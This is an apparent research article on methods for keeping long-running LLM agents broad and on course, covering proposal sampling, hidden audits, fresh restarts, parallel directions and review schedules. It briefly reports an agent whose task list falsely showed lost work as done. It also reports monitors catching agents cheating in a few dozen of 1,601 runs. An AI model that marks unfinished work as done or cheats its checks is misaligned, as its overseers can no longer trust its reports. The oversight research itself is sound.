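The harness may also load only part of the notes. According to *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal website, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md in full but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own memory file. An agent that adds new notes at the bottom of a long file could therefore start each session without its latest ones.

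It is less clear that length alone makes instruction files harmful. Anthropic claims in its documentation that Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently. Gloaguen and colleagues found that length did not significantly affect success, but the developers' files they tested had at most about 2,000 words, far fewer than some agents accumulate.

Instructions can also stay in use after the model they were written for has been replaced. Anthropic's engineers built frequent context resets into their harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled. They dropped the resets when a later model no longer needed them. A line in an instruction file is easier to overlook than a feature like this. The rule that made one agent rotate through six types of activity would still make a new model rotate, even if that model didn't tend to repeat itself.

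Finally, a record can be false. In three consecutive cycles, the agent with the timing rule drafted articles, saved them to a temporary copy of the project and marked the tasks as done. The temporary copy was deleted at the end of each session, and the articles were lost. Because the task list still showed them as done, the agent had no reason to write them again. It now confirms that its work is in the permanent copy before marking a task as done.

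## Which methods keep a long-running agent broad or on course?

A shared file changes what the model reads before it chooses its next task. A harness can also intervene in the choice by prompting the model for several proposals and picking one, or by rejecting a proposal that repeats earlier work. It can also restart the agent or undo what the agent did. He et al. tested several of these interventions together on their research loops, where most of the later edits had been small changes of the same few kinds.

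### Choosing among several proposals

He and colleagues' method, Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS), adds these steps to an ordinary research loop:

1. The model writes eight proposals. The harness sorts them into the nine kinds of edit and gives more weight to kinds that are rare among the last 20 accepted edits.
2. The harness drops any proposal whose description is too close in meaning to one of the last 200 accepted edits, which means a cosine similarity above 0.85.
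3. It draws one of the remaining proposals at random, in proportion to the weights, and runs it as usual.
4. Every ten iterations, it compares the gain on the loop's own score with the gain on an audit, a set of tests whose results the model never sees. If the gap is too large, the harness restores the last version of the code that passed and tells the model so, without giving any audit figures.

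The weight of a proposal is exp(−log p / τ), where p is the share of its kind among the last 20 accepted edits. He and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weight simply 1/p. As an invented example, suppose the last 20 edits were 10 to the optimiser, 6 to the learning-rate schedule, 3 to the architecture and 1 to the data, and the model now makes these eight proposals:

| Kind | Recent share (p) | Weight (1/p) | Proposals | Total weight | Chance of selection |
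|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 0.50 | 2.0 | 5 | 10.0 | 27% |
| Schedule | 0.30 | 3.3 | 2 | 6.7 | 18% |
| Data | 0.05 | 20.0 | 1 | 20.0 | 55% |

With equal weights, the data edit would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen. The weighting can only favour kinds of edit that the model has proposed, so it would have no effect if all eight proposals changed the optimiser. A kind with no recent edits would get an infinite weight, so p needs a minimum value above zero.

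The memory in the second step catches repeats among proposals of the same kind. For example, a second proposal to lengthen the warm-up slightly would probably fail the similarity test, even if it changed a different line of code.

#### Did the edits get better, or only more varied?

The ordinary loop lost 68% of its active clusters of similar edits over a run, compared with 21% for the loop with DAPS, which He and colleagues report as a 69.1% reduction in cluster decay.

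This figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The harness rejects proposals with similar descriptions, and the cluster count measures how similar the descriptions are, so almost any filter of this kind would improve the count. The same problem arose with the agent whose activity log forced it to rotate through six types of work.

The blind tests are better evidence because nothing in the loop reads them, and He and colleagues ran them once, after each run had ended. On average, 41% of the ordinary loop's gain carried over to these tests, compared with 74% of DAPS's gain. The relative improvement, calculated for each task and then averaged, is 83.7%. On the loop's own score, DAPS's gain was only about 2% smaller than the ordinary loop's.

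On the audit tests, the agent did only slightly better than random edits in the ordinary loop, but clearly better with DAPS. Its audited gain on the maths task with DAPS was about 8.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary loop and 4.1 for random edits, and the ratios were similar on the other three tasks. So the model's ability to respond to results did help once the harness stopped it from making the same few kinds of edit.

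He and colleagues also tested the parts of DAPS separately, along with two simpler remedies. The table shows averages across the four tasks, and its third column is based on the audit tests.

| Version | Gain on the loop's score (ordinary = 1) | Share of gain that carried over | Clusters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 1.00 | 44% | 68% |
| Higher temperature | 0.94 | 46% | 61% |
| Written reflection | 0.97 | 48% | 59% |
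| Weighting only | 0.99 | 58% | 46% |
| Memory only | 0.98 | 61% | 39% |
| Audit and reversion only | 0.95 | 67% | 55% |
| Weighting and memory | 0.99 | 71% | 28% |
| All of DAPS | 0.98 | 79% | 21% |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 made almost no difference. He et al. expected this because they think randomness changes the details of an edit more than the type of edit. Reflection, in which the model reads a written summary of its progress before each step, did little better.

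The audit raised the carry-over more than any other single part, but most of the narrowing continued. Reversion removes bad edits after they are made, and the model then bases its next proposals on the same preferences.

Memory reduced the loss of clusters more than weighting did, which contradicts He and colleagues' theory. They predicted that memory would help only modestly and that weighting would help more, because only weighting acts on the model's preference for certain kinds of edit. Most tasks had only three runs, so the difference could be noise. It could also come from the overlap between the filter and the cluster count.

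#### Cost, settings and scope

DAPS adds about four seconds to an iteration. This is 1.35% of the time because each iteration runs code for up to five minutes, but it would be about 14% for an agent whose cycles last 30 seconds. The time figure doesn't include the extra tokens used to write eight proposals instead of one.

The similarity threshold can be set too high or too low. On the instruction task, a threshold of 0.95 let nearly every proposal through, and the carry-over fell from 80% to 51%. A threshold of 0.75 blocked so many proposals that the gain on the loop's score dropped from 8.8 points to 7.7.

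A self-directed agent has no score to audit, but the weighting and memory in DAPS don't need one, and together they account for most of the benefit. Someone would have to replace the nine kinds of edit with subject categories. We can only guess whether the method would still work, because He and colleagues limit their main claims to loops that edit machine-learning code. In their single run of 1,000 iterations, mechanism entropy ended at 1.63 nats with DAPS and 0.94 without it, so the effect lasted at least in that run.

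### Warnings and archives

A harness can also warn an agent that it is repeating itself and let the agent decide whether to act on the warning. Szeider built this into his task-free agents. The harness compares the embeddings of an agent's reflections across cycles and sends the agent a note when their similarity is moderate (above 70%) or high (above 80%).

The warnings rarely appeared in runs of ten cycles, so Szeider's study can't show whether they work. He suggests they might be useful in longer runs.

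A warning like this could easily miss a narrow agent. O3-B never left the subject of ants, but an embedding model might not rate its notes on biology, pseudocode and stability conditions as similar. The warning could also raise false alarms. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even though their ideas differed, and an agent's reflections all respond to the same template. A threshold based on the agent's own early cycles would probably be safer than a fixed one.

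Novelty archives come from open-endedness research, which studies how a search can keep producing new things. The archive stores earlier results, and a new result scores highly if it is far from its nearest neighbours in the archive. Lai and colleagues' distance to peers is a similar measure, but it compares an agent with other agents' posts rather than with its own past. The memory in DAPS is a small archive that returns only a yes or no instead of a score.

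An archive can also store earlier states to return to. Go-Explore, a method from 2021, saves promising states and returns to one of them before exploring further. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a forerunner of its own method. An LLM agent could use the same approach to reopen a project it dropped 100 cycles ago.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests a looser version with language models. Its agents look for training methods that fix faults in small models, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and power seeking. Two extra agents could use a method only if a language-model judge rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41.

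The novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the novel power-seeking method did much better than the usual one, and the novel sycophancy method did worse. Two cases with opposite results are weak evidence about whether novelty helps, but they show that a filter can push an agent away from its usual approach.

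Li reports that a "divergence" setting for his fictional characters cut repeated themes from 61.8% of events to 39.4% and raised the number of themes over 40 days from 55 to 103. His company keeps the method secret, so nobody else can use it or check why it worked.

### Asking for a list and drawing from it

If one subject dominates a model's first choice, a harness can ask for several subjects and pick among them. The best-known version of this method is verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and code that then draws one joke at random according to those probabilities. The list includes answers that the model would rarely give if asked for only one.

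Suppose a self-directed agent lists five subjects with probabilities: cellular automata 50%, bridges 20%, sonnets 15%, tides 10% and Roman roads 5%. Sampling from those probabilities picks automata half the time, and the long-run evenness of the choices is 83%. If the aim is breadth, the harness can instead give each subject the same chance.

Code should make the random draw because instruction-tuned models sample badly, even from distributions they can describe (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026). One of that paper's test prompts includes feedback that the model had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target. The verbalized-sampling prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) nevertheless instructs the model to "randomly sample the responses from the full distribution".

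Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, with a plain request for many answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84.3% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model write several answers in one context, which includes the answers it has already listed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tests a plain request for 2, 8 or 32 answers that explicitly tells the model to make them differ.

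*Gacha Decoding* also describes a two-stage method in which the model writes a plan at a temperature of 1.2, then carries it out at the normal temperature. An agent could use this to choose its subjects more randomly without making its code or prose more erratic. He et al. found little benefit from a temperature of 1.2, but they applied it to the whole proposal, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from using it only for planning.

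These methods have mostly produced more varied answers to single questions. An agent that picks bridges as its topic from a list may still drift back to automata a few cycles later if its folder is full of work on automata.

### Fresh starts from the same files

Cai and colleagues ran the same research agent eight times on one programming task. The runs levelled off at scores between 68 and 100, and each mostly kept to one family of solutions, which they call an idea basin. The agents stayed in their basins even though the harness regularly compacted the conversation, so a summary of old reasoning evidently keeps enough of it to hold an agent to the same family of solutions.

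One remedy, fork-and-flush, starts four agents in empty folders and continues with whichever scores highest. When the run has used a third of its budget, the harness copies that agent's folder to four new agents with empty conversations. Each gets about 6% of the total budget, then the best one continues and the others stop. The harness repeats this when the run has used two thirds of its budget.

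Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78 on 13 tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is the worst result on a task and 1 the best. For the same money, one uninterrupted run averaged 0.47, and the best of four separate shorter runs averaged 0.54.

On the 11 cheaper tasks, they also separated the two ingredients.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One uninterrupted run | 0.45 |
| Clear the conversation, no branches | 0.55 |
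| Branch, keep the conversation | 0.57 |
| Branch and clear | 0.71 |

A case from a shape-packing task helps explain why the combination works. Four agents started from the same files with no conversation. Three stayed very close to the existing solution, and the fourth switched to a different approach, which led to a better score. The files can keep an agent close to the existing solution, so a single fresh start will often change nothing. Starting four agents makes it more likely that one of them tries a different approach.

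The method gives twelve branches 6% of the budget each, and the harness then discards nine of them, so 54% of the budget is wasted by design. The method still beat the uninterrupted run, even though the winning line of work received less than half the money. Individual runs cost roughly $60 to $1,000, so the waste is affordable for a research problem but perhaps not for an idle agent on somebody's laptop.

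The uninterrupted run did better on one task, a cryptanalysis problem, where it averaged 155 against 145 for fork-and-flush. Staying with one attack for a long time may work better on this problem. The difference could also be chance, since there were only five fork-and-flush runs on that task and their scores varied a good deal.

Fork-and-flush needs a score to choose the leader. Without one, a person or another model would have to compare four folders and decide which to continue, which could introduce bias. Clearing the conversation on a schedule doesn't require this choice. Cursor's team also found that its agents needed periodic fresh starts.

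### Different starting points for parallel agents

Copies of one model tend to pick the same next problem, as Carlini found with his compiler. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether different starting directions prevent this in research. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Each agent had its own sandbox, and all nine shared their findings and code.

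Wen and colleagues compared a team of agents that each received their own research direction with a team that received none. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and measured how varied the ideas were by calculating the entropy across the agents at each point in time. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed team remained varied, improved faster and ended with a higher score.

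Its entropy was high at the start because the agents were designed to begin in different places. The more informative result is that they didn't converge later, even though they could all read about each other's successes. But the comparison covers only two teams, and the nine agents shared a forum, so their results aren't independent.

Wen and colleagues kept the directions vague on purpose. For example, Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes suggesting that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another think about reweighting the data. In development runs, the researchers also tried giving agents a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand, and progress was much slower. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded good but failed after the agents had committed to them. A fixed workflow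 also hurt, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had tested the assumption behind an idea.

Wen and colleagues also object to any method that judges directions by their scores. Evolutionary search can keep ideas varied by favouring neglected directions, but it uses only the result of each attempt. If training fails because of one bad setting, the search may drop the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the training log could fix the setting and try again.

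Chen and colleagues found less benefit from assigning directions. They started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and let another 30 choose their own, and the two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents had to implement the assigned idea faithfully before changing it, so the disagreement may only confirm that specific ideas work less well than vague directions. The studies also used different tasks and models.

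The agents converged strongly on one type of method for each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Every iteration began with a fresh session, but the agents read a shared survey of the literature, a leaderboard and their own notes, which would have led them to the same methods each time.

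It isn't clear that this did any harm. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they scored. For two of the failures, the agents changed their main training method when another one did better. Sharing may also be worth some convergence, since removing the forum in a single test on sycophancy reduced the improvement from 23.3% of the possible gain to 17.1%.

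### How often should a person check?

A person can notice problems that an automatic measure wasn't designed to find, such as a week of competent work on the wrong subject. How much the agent does before anyone notices depends on how often someone checks. If an agent runs every half hour and is equally likely to drift at any time, it will on average have run 24 sessions after drifting by the next daily check, or 168 by the next weekly one. If each check takes 20 minutes, someone who spends six hours a day on checks can cover 18 agents daily.

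Nobody seems to have tested different review schedules on long-running agents. The closest evidence comes from the automatic audit in DAPS. On the instruction task, 81% of the gain carried over when the harness checked every five iterations, 80% when it checked every ten, and 77% when it checked every twenty. Checking a quarter as often therefore lowered the figure by only four percentage points, although weighting and memory were also keeping the loop on course between checks.

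The audit caused a reversion in about 2.7 of the 30 checks in a run. A person doing these checks would approve the work about nine times out of ten, which would make it hard to stay attentive.

Human attention can quickly cost more than the agents, based on Chen and colleagues' figures of about $4 an hour in model fees for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the hardware. The search for one fix produced roughly 150 scored methods, and a researcher who spent 15 minutes on each would need 37.5 hours, at a cost of about $5,600.

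Chen and colleagues require each agent to write a short paper about its method before training starts, to make review quicker. The agent can't change the paper afterwards, so it can't adjust its reasons to fit the result. Automatic monitors then check the code and the record of each run. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, few enough for a person to read.

Those monitors are designed to detect cheating and would not flag an honest agent that had worked on the same subject for a month. A reviewer checking for drift needs other evidence, such as a weekly count of subjects and a few randomly chosen sessions. Someone other than the agent should assign the subjects, and any correction should go in a file that the harness reloads.

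### Breadth, depth or a human's goal

The right method depends on whether the agent should cover many subjects, get far with one, or finish a job. Most of these methods have been tested for only one of these aims, so several of the entries below are judgements based on how the method works.

| Method | Breadth | Depth | Fidelity to a human's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting and memory | Large gain in research loops | Can interrupt a project that needs similar steps | Helped where the goal was real improvement; would obstruct repetitive work |
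| Audit and reversion | Small gain | Protects good work from later damage | Large gain, if the audit tests what the person wants |
| Similarity warnings | Untested | Little risk, since the agent can ignore them | Could distract an agent from a repetitive job |
| Drawing from a list | More varied answers; untested on long runs | Poor if the harness draws every cycle | None, unless a person approves the list |
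| Fork-and-flush | Reaches more kinds of solution | Usually better scores, but worse on one task | Follows whatever score picks the leader |
| Vague directions for each agent | Kept one team varied | Lets each agent stay with its direction | Good, if a person sets the directions |
| Human review | Depends on what the reviewer looks for | Frequent changes would disrupt long projects | Good, within the limits of attention |

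Methods that keep an agent broad can be a poor fit for repetitive work. An agent cataloguing the museum's 4,000 photographs should do nearly the same thing for each one. A memory filter might reject the second entry because it resembles the first. Weighting towards rare kinds of work would encourage the agent to redesign the search page, which is the drift the museum wants to prevent. The museum would do better to count finished entries and check 20 of them each week.

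Ou's 80/20 rule favours depth over breadth. A harness could alternate between the two by drawing a new subject every 50 cycles, starting the agent with an empty conversation and a new folder, and not intervening until the next draw. It would archive the old folders so that a later draw could return to a project that had been going well. The number 50 is arbitrary. The interval would need to be long enough for the agent to get past the obvious first version of a project, but short enough that it doesn't move on to trivial changes such as renaming variables.
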